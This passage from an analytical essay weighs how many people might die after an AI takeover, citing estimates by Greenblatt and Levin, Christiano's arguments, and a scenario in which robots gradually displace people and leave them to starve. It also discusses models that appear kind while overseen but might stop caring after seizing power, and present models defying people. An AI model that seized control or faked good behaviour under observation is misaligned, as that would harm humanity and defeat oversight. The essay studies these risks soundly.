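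A system might also never act on something it cares about so little. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take almost no resources. He thinks a superintelligence would probably do better. This seems right for a single planner that considers every use of its resources, but less so for millions of copies that each manage one mine or factory and have no instructions about people.

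Finally, the system might care about people in a harmful way. People feature heavily in its training, so it could end up with strong preferences about them that they would hate, such as wanting to rewire their brains so that they approved of it. Christiano adds that the system might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or might simply dislike people. Since sparing people would take so few resources, he argues, even a slight wish for them to live or die would matter more than those resources. Greenblatt gives a harmful preference only a 4 percent chance of causing extinction, because he expects that most systems, on reflection, would not want anything as specific as a particular fate for the people now alive.

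### Whether half of humanity could die

Greenblatt's 50 percent is an average across outcomes in which nearly everyone lives, nearly everyone dies, or the death toll is somewhere in between. The researcher John-Clark Levin thinks the outcomes in between are unlikely. He expects people would fight back if they saw the oceans starting to boil. They would either defeat the system before it was strong enough to stop them, or it would wipe them out to end the threat. In his view, industry could kill billions by accident and leave the rest alive only if the system cared enough about people to disarm them gently, but not enough to save most of them.

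Levin adds that societies tend to hold out until their defences fail and then collapse quickly. In a pandemic, hospitals keep deaths down until they are full, and an army may protect civilians from a massacre until it loses. He also compares a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

His estimates, unlike Greenblatt's, include the possibility that no takeover happens:

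| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a few people kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
| Fewer than 1% die | 63% |

Assuming a takeover, he expects about 89 percent of people to die, whereas Greenblatt expects 50 percent. The 89 percent is consistent with his other numbers if a takeover occurs only in the first two rows and about half of humanity dies in the second, because (29 + 4) / 37 is 89 percent. On that reading, the first row has a 78 percent chance given a takeover. That row includes survival in captivity, so his estimate for extinction itself must be lower.

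Levin's argument works best while a takeover is incomplete and people still have weapons and factories to fight with. If the system already has effectively all power, it could stop a revolt without killing everyone, as the German occupiers did in the Netherlands. The airliner comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a crash hits all the passengers at once, while people live all over the world, and killing the last one percent is much harder than killing most of the others. However, an overheated planet would affect everyone, and Levin's doubts about a middle outcome seem reasonable in that case. If industry doubled every year, the Earth would go from dangerous to unlivable in a few years, so survivors would probably need the system's help.

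### Extinction that nobody intends

Everyone could also die without any single system deciding to kill them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several ways all or almost all people could die. In one, nobody aims to kill anyone. Robots become common household assistants in 2027 and gain legal rights in more and more countries. From 2030 they join the workforce as independent workers, and they soon produce and buy most of the world's goods. People become a small, poor minority of customers and voters.

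Landowners then find that solar panels for machines pay better than crops. Food becomes scarce, and pollution that doesn't harm machines poisons people in some regions. The robots kill some violent protesters, and most of the remaining people starve within a few years after the world abandons agriculture. Noah Smith expected governments to prevent this outcome, but by then the voters and many of the officials are machines.

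The dates look much too early, given how few humanoid robots exist so far, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the dates. People give up their power legally and one step at a time, without a war, a plague, a secret plan or even a takeover in the usual sense. This is harder to resist than an attack, because there may be no moment when most people see that they have to act.

Whether people survive still depends on the robots' motives. The robots in the story promise to give their earnings to charity, and feeding the last few million people would take a tiny share of those earnings. People would starve only if almost none of the robots cared enough to buy them food. Critch and Tsimerman write that the moral argument for saving people has little political force by then, but a single wealthy robot that still wanted to save them could buy an island and some farms, provided the other robots respected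 its property. Christiano's case for slight concern is therefore stronger if many independent machines are at peace than if they are at war.

### What today's models can reveal about motives

Several of the disputed points are about facts that nobody can yet observe. Soares and Christiano disagree mainly about how likely training is to leave a system with some concern for existing people, and whether that concern would stay the same as the system became more capable. Whether people would survive also depends on how much the system would mind waiting and whether it would have rivals. Experiments on the models of 2025 and 2026 give only weak evidence about how likely training is to produce such concern.

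Researchers can test for a slight preference by asking a model to choose between two almost equally good plans, one of which harms people. If the model regularly chose the harmful plan, that would count against Christiano's side. Choosing the harmless plan would be weaker evidence in his favor, because developers reward models for appearing kind while people are in charge. A model that would stop caring after a takeover could pass the same test.

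Present models' misbehaviour may be more informative. Levin argues that when these models defy people, they usually seem to have slipped into a confused or malicious character, and are seldom calculating how to get more resources. A superintelligence that went wrong in the same way might kill people even if this badly damaged its own interests, and it would make no difference that sparing them would take few resources. But a system that often acted irrationally might also be less able to take over, and developers might notice the problem sooner. Language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of both concern for the weak and cruelty, and nobody knows how much of either would remain in a system that no longer needed people's approval.
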